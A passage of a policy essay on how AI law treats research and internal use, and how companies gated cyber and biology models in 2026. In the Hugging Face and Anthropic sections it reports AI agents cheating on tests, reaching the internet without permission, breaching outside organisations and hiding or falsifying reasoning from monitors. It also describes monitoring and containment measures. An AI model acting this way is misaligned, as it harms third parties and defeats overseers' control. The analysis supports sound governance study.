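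Nobody has publicly reported a leak of AlphaFold 3's weights. Diversion to commercial use would be hard to notice, because a predicted structure that a company got from a university would be a list of atomic positions that looked much like any other predicted structure. DeepMind released the weights because scientists wanted to check and extend its work, and it had not made the release conditional on a safety finding. Since Boltz-1 appeared, the research-only terms have mainly restricted people who specifically want DeepMind's version.

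### Was the restriction futile?

The argument for this view is that outsiders soon got the same model or a close equivalent. This took about six months for the full GPT-2, a week for LLaMA, and four months for AlphaFold 3, counting to the release of Chai-1. Meanwhile, the rules delayed people who obeyed them, such as a small company that wanted to build a product on LLaMA.

This argument is strongest when developers give the weights to many outsiders. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives another example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it on a server. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked a model by the French company Mistral. But there is no publicly known leak of the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, which OpenAI ran on servers for millions of users. Hosting a model cannot stop others from training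 their own, as others did after AlphaFold 3, but two students with $50,000 of computing could not have matched GPT-4 in 2023.

The other reading is that restriction gained time. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust to language models. It got some months and several useful studies, and a few other developers also waited. It is doubtful that this made anyone safer, because GPT-2's text was often incoherent and the misuse OpenAI feared had hardly begun by the time it released the full model. Generated spam and fake news became common later, but mostly came from better models.

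The releases of this period gave considerable evidence that research-only weights leak, but little about what happens when the leaked model is dangerous, because neither GPT-2 nor the first LLaMA is known to have caused a disaster after anyone could download it. A developer with a more dangerous model, such as those that companies restricted in 2026, therefore cannot conclude from this period that a leak would be harmless, or that nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release, would be enough time to prepare for one.

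## Research exemptions in AI law, and what has happened inside the research stage, 2024–2026

After the LLaMA leak, a developer with a more dangerous model could take the obvious precaution of keeping the weights on its own servers. Its staff could still use the model there for months before a release, or without ever releasing it, which is usually called internal deployment. Most AI rules written since 2024 cover what companies offer to other people, and several exempt earlier work as research. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents weaken the case for exempting research on the grounds that a model can do little harm before its release.

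### The EU's two exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's model for classifying galaxies qualifies, but probably not if the university built it partly to sell to telescope makers. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This applies to companies preparing products for sale as well as to universities. Neither exclusion limits the size or abilities of the model, so there is no equivalent of the 100 g limit on the nerve agent a laboratory may make without telling an inspector.

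Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that wants to test a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, on real applicants before selling it must submit a plan to the national authority and get the applicants' informed consent. It must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The test may last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more.

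Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes three statements about general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) that are hard to reconcile. First, the duties on such models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Second, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Third, the recital excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, as does the binding definition in Article 3.

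### A model that builds its successor

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, decides it is too risky to sell, and then uses it for eight months to write code, design experiments and check data for the next model. It is hard to say whether the Act covers those eight months.

The developer could claim the Article 2(6) exemption by arguing that AI research counts as scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research, but the claim looks weak because the developer wants to make a product. If ordinary product engineering counted, the word "scientific" would exclude almost nothing.

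Article 2(8) helps the developer more. It clearly covers the staff who test the January model to find out what it can do. The staff who use the model to write code are studying its successor, with the January model as a tool. But the developer can answer that it also learns about the January model from this daily use. The same work could be both use of a tool and research on it, much as selling hemp could be both commerce and marketing research.

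Under recital 97, it matters whether the work is essential to a product. Customers will eventually buy the successor, which suggests that it is, but the developer might reply that it could have built the successor more slowly without help. If the January model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the recital's sentence about systemic risk seems to subject the developer to the Act's obligations, but a recital cannot create a duty that the Act's articles do not contain.

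Where a company uses or sells its model may matter more than any of this. The Act's duties on models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A San Francisco company that uses an unreleased model only in that city has not placed it on the EU market, and would probably have no duties under the Act for the January model. When it starts selling the successor in Europe, it must assess systemic risks from the successor's development as well as from its use. That assessment might cover the eight months, but it would come too late to prevent any harm during them.

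### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies once a developer starts training a large enough model. It requires the biggest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law would therefore cover the eight months in the example, although it leaves the choice of precautions largely to the developer.

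New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow much of California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's |
| Treatment of research | Excludes purely scientific models, and work before market placement | No general exclusion, but lending a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment | Exempts accredited colleges and universities as far as they do academic research |
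| Internal use | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

New York's academic exemption depends on both the institution and the activity, so a university that builds a model for a company cannot rely on it. For now it hardly matters. If an H100 chip does a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them would take

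10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the threshold. Few universities have anything close to that.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company and steals data, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, may not meet the definition.

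### Licences that start before release

Some campaigners want governments to license development itself. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes the basic argument in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. A laboratory may create a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose to study it, as virologists do with pathogens in gain-of-function research. Even if the laboratory decides not to release the model, somebody could steal it or deploy it by mistake.

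*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if the new product were not significantly more capable.

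The stages are training, computing and applications, so researchers would get no licence of their own and no exemption. The lack of an exemption matters because the compute threshold is low. An H100's top speed for this kind of work is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100 of them reach the threshold, and some universities own more. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need about three years at full speed to train one model of 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is presumably meant to stop developers from splitting a large run among many small sites, but it would also cover many people who could never train a dangerous model. ControlAI would also ban some things at any size, including AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The developer in the example would then be breaking the law from the first day it used the January model.

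Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would be deliberately limited and open to everyone. Models for research and development would be more capable, and their users would have to register and identify themselves as the capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable (frontier) models, and nobody could download them. An independent body would score each system on its capability, autonomy, intended field, and declared use and safety record. Each system would fall into the highest tier that any one of its scores indicated.

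Under Toh and Jain's scheme, a research purpose never gives a user easier access to a more dangerous model, because purpose "cannot lower the tier that capability demands". This is close to the opposite of a research-only exemption, and it removes much of the incentive to lie about purpose. But the tiers govern who may use a finished system, and Toh and Jain say much less about the developer's own staff, who use it first.

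In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider two measures together. The first is a government approval process for training models, releasing their weights and providing access through a developer's servers. They compare this process with the separate construction permits and operating licences for American reactors. The second is a classification system, modelled on the secrecy system of the Atomic Energy Act, under which scientists could publish certain findings about AI only after the government had declassified them.

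Classification would reverse the usual arrangement, in which use is restricted but research is not. Mark and Scher give an example of why a government might want it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding the result may have slowed the German weapons programme. However, physicists had already published most of the underlying science, much as AI researchers have now.

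### Constitutional objections

The main American objection to both measures is that they are prior restraints on speech, the same objection Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption export rules. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. This is unsettled, partly because the opinion in Bernstein's case was withdrawn and so binds no court.

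They expect approval rules to survive even if courts decide that models are speech. American courts have sometimes accepted licensing of speech when the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and submit to prompt review by a judge. An AI regulator could follow the same steps, but deciding quickly would be difficult because testing a model properly can take months. A regulator that had to decide in weeks might approve models it did not understand.

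Classifying research has a weaker legal basis. Courts presume a ban on publication unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. It would be harder still to show that a new training method poses an immediate danger, since the harm would come only after somebody had spent months and a great deal of money using it. Mark and Scher concede that a classification scheme may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) meets this test.

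Administrative law raises objections too. The Supreme Court expects Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not simply base a licensing system on old statutes. Even with a new law, writing regulations usually takes longer than training a new model. Mark and Scher consider due process a smaller worry, as long as the law states clearly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. Their optimism about approval rules is slightly less persuasive because they favour such rules and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

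### The Hugging Face attack

These arguments matter more because research is not always safely contained. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own using tools such as web browsers and code, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts other people's models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, but breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents fewer restrictions than its public models have, to measure what they could do.

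| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during a training run, which OpenAI had not allowed |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
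| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

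Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the attack, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from test environments. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet. The people who handled the security incident in July did not realize how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

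OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, wrote a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the eight weeks before that, when the company might have stopped the problem. That account is fairly candid, but an outside investigator might have asked different questions about who knew what in May.

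The first section's tests for whether a research-only exemption has held don't quite fit this case, because they are based on the assumption that a technology stays where people put it. No outsider got hold of the model, so this was not leakage, and it was hardly diversion, since no member of staff used the model for a forbidden purpose. In the worked example, P was the chance that a dangerous technology gets out because it leaks or passes the tests. For AI agents, P must also include the chance that it gets out by itself.

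The EU's limit on real-world testing would not have helped much, because it covers only testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that gains unplanned access to a third party's servers is outside the laboratory, but nobody is testing it there for that purpose.

### Pauses, and an offline copy of the web

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored this work piece by piece. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

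OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That expense, combined with competition with other developers, is a reason to expect pressure to cut monitoring.

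By September OpenAI had replaced the live internet in its training environment with a stored copy of part of the web, where models can practise browsing. On 20 September a model in training still gained limited access to the real internet through a mistake in the network settings. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

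During the pause, OpenAI set its own cyber models to attack the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with an outside connection. OpenAI's statement puts this more favourably, saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while evading its monitors. Both accounts can be true, since a model exploiting the weaknesses would probably have been detected. On 22 October, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The next day, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the offline arrangement in detail.

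Cutting off the internet limits what a model can reach, whatever it is trying to do, much as low-enriched fuel limits what a reactor's owner can do. But this restriction applies only during training and testing. Once a model is deployed internally, which can be well before any customer sees it, OpenAI's employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour.

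OpenAI has also proposed a stricter condition for training itself. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper admits that such documents cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal is roughly the training licence that campaigners want, except that OpenAI would decide whether to approve its own training runs.

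### Anthropic, Australia and the lawsuit

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. One of them published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

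OpenAI has also admitted that its models gained unplanned access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing, in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and acknowledged that the company had responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. NDTV reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

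California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the July attack one of at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least that many times during testing. The incidents could range from blocked connections to serious intrusions, and no court has yet examined the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified those affected and tightened its controls. It also said California was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

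The complaint relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This is an indirect way to regulate research. The state argues in part that OpenAI misled people by promising that its experiments took place under strict controls. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground, so this argument discourages developers from making such promises. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, and if it succeeds, other states could use it against any laboratory whose models escape its control.

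On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The last three study model behaviour or internals. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers.

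The blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors instead get the access OpenAI agrees each study needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms restrict assessors more than an IAEA inspector would accept for nuclear material, but they let outsiders examine models before release, whereas EU law largely leaves that examination to the developer.

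### Models that may never be released

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' newest models should ever reach the public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that some internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal deployment only, and some thought that the companies should stop training new ones.

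Two dozen sources is a large number for a story like this, and the summer's incidents make their account more believable. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many work at each company. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills writes that "many employees" hold this view, which could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

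OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some evidence supports this. According to Bloomberg (2026), the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra update in September, partly because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold its work at its own expense.

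Anthropic's answer seems right, given that an internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal protects against some dangers, mainly misuse by customers. But it does little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and it means only the developer can use the model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if power is widely shared.

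AI companies already do valuable work with unreleased models. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A company could keep a model from outsiders indefinitely while publishing results or selling products built with it. Under SB 53, the company would still have to assess the model's risks and report to the state. The EU's AI Act might impose no obligations, because the model would never leave the research stage.

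## Restricted cyber and biology models, 2026: how companies choose users and widen access

If a company keeps a model to itself, people can't use it to protect themselves. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software better than almost any human. The company gave about 50 organisations access instead of selling the model or withholding it entirely. OpenAI and Google built similar trusted access programmes, which give verified users models, or functions of them, that other users can't get. Access widened quickly, and by late November a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a phone could apply for the latest Mythos model. Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

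### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explains why the company withheld Mythos Preview. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of them without human steering, and it often wrote a working attack, or exploit, too. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful people, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

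In the economic models described earlier, a planner holds a technology back to learn whether it is dangerous. Anthropic, however, already thought Mythos Preview was dangerous. It staged access to give other people time to repair their software, so the programme's success depends largely on how much they repaired.

The launch partners were 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's rival Google. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source software, and to stage test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

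Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintained code that such operators rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, names Samsung Electronics, the payments network SWIFT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the new members.

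Anthropic chose organisations by how much harm an attack on them would do. This gives the model to organisations where repairs protect the most people, but it does not show whether they will keep their access secure. Each new member therefore also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

According to press reports that April, unapproved users had been using Mythos Preview from launch day. Anthropic said it was investigating. Glasswing therefore failed the leakage test almost at once, even though it had only about 50 members. Fifty large organisations can have thousands of employees and contractors between them, and the number of people who can reach a model matters more than the number of contracts. But Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could shut the intruders out once it found them, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked.

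### One model, two sets of permissions

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to sell models of the same class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It would try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms this was dependent learning, since only real users can show how well a filter works, and starting with a weaker model would let Anthropic learn this at less risk.

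Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of the Mythos class for general customers, on 9 June.

Seven days is a short time to solve a problem that Anthropic had just called a major challenge. Outsiders could not tell whether the work was nearly finished when the company wrote the earlier post or whether it had decided that somewhat weaker protection would do. Anthropic did better than Meta had with LLaMA, because it named a condition for general access in advance. But it did not say how strong the model safeguards had to be, and it judged for itself whether they were strong enough.

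Since then Anthropic has sold the same model under two names. Ordinary customers get Fable, which has strict filters, and verified organisations get Mythos, which has fewer. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the two versions as identical apart from their safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, gives the same account of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

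This arrangement lets the public use the model for law, medicine or ordinary programming while Anthropic blocks a small part of what it can do. The company can also widen or withdraw access by changing an account setting, without training or delivering anything. But only a filter keeps Fable's customers from using the restricted abilities, so a user who bypasses it effectively has access to Mythos.

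Writing a good filter is hard because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A bank's engineer may ask for an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a thief may ask for the same exploit to use it. A filter based only on the wording of requests will either block both or help both. Verification lets the developer loosen the filter for people it has reason to trust.

Anthropic also gave firms a way to benefit from Mythos 5 without joining Glasswing. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, dated 21 August, announced that the model had been added to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and can propose fixes. The company also planned to add it to its partners' security tools. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the scans were available to companies with Claude Enterprise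 subscriptions.

### Anthropic's terms in November 2026

On 6 October Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered less capable models, and moved Glasswing's members into its highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms, which include Mythos 5.2 in every tier:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
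| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

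An individual proves their identity with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks, a description of the applicant's security work and a promise about login security are enough for Defense Access.

A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a current certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone responsible for the target approves each test beforehand, and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted report. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of a recent job.

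These checks are much better at establishing someone's identity and employer than their intentions. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and "any request with stated malicious intent", but a criminal can leave the intent out. The requirement for prior approval of each test is more useful, because an investigator could later ask to see the approval. This is a little like Japan's published whaling plans, which a court could compare with the catch.

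Several conditions are meant to stop outsiders from using an honest customer's account. In the lowest tier, organisations must promise to use multi-factor login and to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The upper tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Organisations vouch for most of this themselves, but Anthropic's system counts the seats in the upper tiers. If a customer exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again.

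Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients may not send the model instructions or see its raw output. The rule is meant to prevent people whom Anthropic has never checked from using the model through a verified firm.

Anthropic monitors use by storing customers' data and running automated checks, and people review what the checks flag. Some organisations are exempt from data storage and may use the programme internally without it. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers more, but it will know less about what they do. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

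The programme reached AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for American government work, on 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Approved teams there can use Mythos 5.2 even with data covered by American arms-export rules.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began Daybreak in June 2026 with the GPT-5.5-Cyber model, a code-checking agent and a scheme for verifying users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 10 August the company split Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer filters for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained to help with attacks.

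Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's figures for how the access levels differ. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, such as getting past a login or linking several flaws into one attack, and the same model completed 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

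Blue makes so little difference on this test because it removes only one of the two protections on OpenAI's general models. It removes the filters that screen requests outside the model, but the model still refuses some requests because it was trained to. The test consists of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still help a good deal with reviewing code. The trained refusals make the general model a little safer if someone gets around a filter, but they also mean that OpenAI has to train a separate model for its most trusted users.

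OpenAI limits both tiers to approved people and organisations. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers* adds hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in. The attestation is a signed statement that the user is authorised to do the work, so a user who lies faces legal trouble as well as a closed account.

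On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to selected Red customers. It rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were early users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, requests from customers' programs must come from an approved network. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do. This check is a sensible addition after the summer's incidents, because an honest user's agent might attack the wrong target.

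### Google's Fairwind

In July, Google began a pilot that limited a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 2 September, it introduced the larger Fairwind programme in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The programme had more than 650 partners, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*, and initially admitted government agencies, critical infrastructure operators and companies whose software many others depend on.

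Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or testing teams, and may not share or resell it. They must use phishing-resistant logins and keep track of what their employees do. Google therefore checks the employer and relies on it to do much of the checking of individuals. This is practical for a hospital network or a telephone company, but someone working alone has no obvious way to get access.

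The three companies check many of the same things with different emphasis:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents for individuals, registration details for organisations | Identity verification and hardware keys | Background checks on organisations and separate logins for users |
| Employer | Proof of a real testing team in the Red Team tier | Approval of individuals or organisations | Internal security teams only |
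| Purpose | Written description, and advance approval of each test by red teams | Signed statement of authorised use | Defensive work and academic research |
| Monitoring | Stored data, automated flags and human review, with some exemptions | Cyber-specific monitoring and checks against the user's authority | Partners track their employees' use |

All three can end a customer's access by closing the account, but the customer keeps every vulnerability and exploit the model has already found.

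### Biology

Liu also describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which serves a similar purpose for biomedical researchers whose work the filters block. The two approvals are separate, so a bank's security team with access to Mythos is still subject to the ordinary biology filters. This makes sense because the team has no professional need to ask about biological viruses.

The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can sometimes send a repair to millions of machines within days of learning about a flaw, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. The better case for restricted biology models is that the filters on general models get in the way of ordinary research on diseases and drugs. Verifying a user's purpose is also likely to be at least as hard as in cybersecurity, since protective and harmful work can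 look alike, as in the dispute over gain-of-function research.

### From first users to general access

For the most capable general models, the restricted stage was short:

| First restricted model | First generally available version | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same model | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same model | About 14 |

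The 63 days are counted from 7 April, but many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before that, so the actual interval was longer. Fable 5 was a successor to Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. A US government order suspended Fable 5 soon after its release, and the government was also involved in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2, a far weaker model, in full.

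In two weeks, a developer can learn whether its filters block too much legitimate work or miss obvious ways around them, but not whether defenders have made good use of their head start. The usual convention in software is to wait 90 days before publishing a newly found flaw, so that the maker has time to respond. Even Fable 5 was released less than 90 days after the Glasswing launch.

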